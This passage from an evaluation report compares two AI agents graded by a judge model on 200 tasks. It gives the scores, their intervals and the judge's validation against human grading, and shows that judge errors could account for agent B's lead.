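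| Agents | A version 2.1 and B version 1.4, at their normal temperatures; models, tools and resource limits in the appendix |
| Runs | One per task for each agent, 5 to 9 October 2026, alternating between agents, with a clean database each time |
| Judge | judge-model-2026-09-14, temperature zero, caching off, one call per run |
| Prompt | Version 3, with the full text in the appendix; written analysis, then pass or fail |
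| Judge's input | Task, policy and complete trajectory, including the agent's closing message |
| Scores | A: 124 of 200, 62% (95% Wilson interval 55% to 68%); B: 134 of 200, 67% (60% to 73%) |
| Paired difference | B ahead by 5.0 points (95% interval −1.9 to 11.9); 30 tasks passed only by B and 20 only by A; exact test p = 0.20 |
| Variation covered | Choice of tasks, chance in the agents' runs and chance in the judge's calls |
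| Variation not covered | Choice of judge and prompt, and the judge's systematic errors |
| Judge repeatability | A second grading changed 6 of A's 200 verdicts and 10 of B's |
| Judge validation for A | On 50 random tasks, the judge passed 27 of 28 real successes and 4 of 22 failures |
| Judge validation for B | On the same 50 tasks, the judge passed 26 of 27 real successes and 7 of 23 failures |
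| Human result | On those 50 tasks, B behind by 2 points (95% interval −16 to 12) |
| Excluded runs | None; 4 runs lost their connection and ran again under a rule set in advance (A 1, B 3); 7 timeouts counted as failures (A 3, B 4) |
| Planned comparisons | One, with no early look at the results |

The claim is only about the judge's verdicts because of the errors recorded in the validation rows. In the sample of 50 tasks, the judge passed 4 of A's failed runs and 7 of B's. At the same rates across all 200 tasks, it would pass about 16 of A's failures and 28 of B's. That difference of 12 tasks is larger than B's lead of 10. The sample is too small to confirm that the judge is easier on B, but it shows that B's lead could come entirely from the judge's errors.

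With five runs per task, the report would also include the intraclass correlation or another measure of consistency.

The report should also include a file of the judge's verdicts on both agents for every task. If the evaluator can publish the trajectories too, other people can grade the same runs with a different judge without paying to run the agents again.
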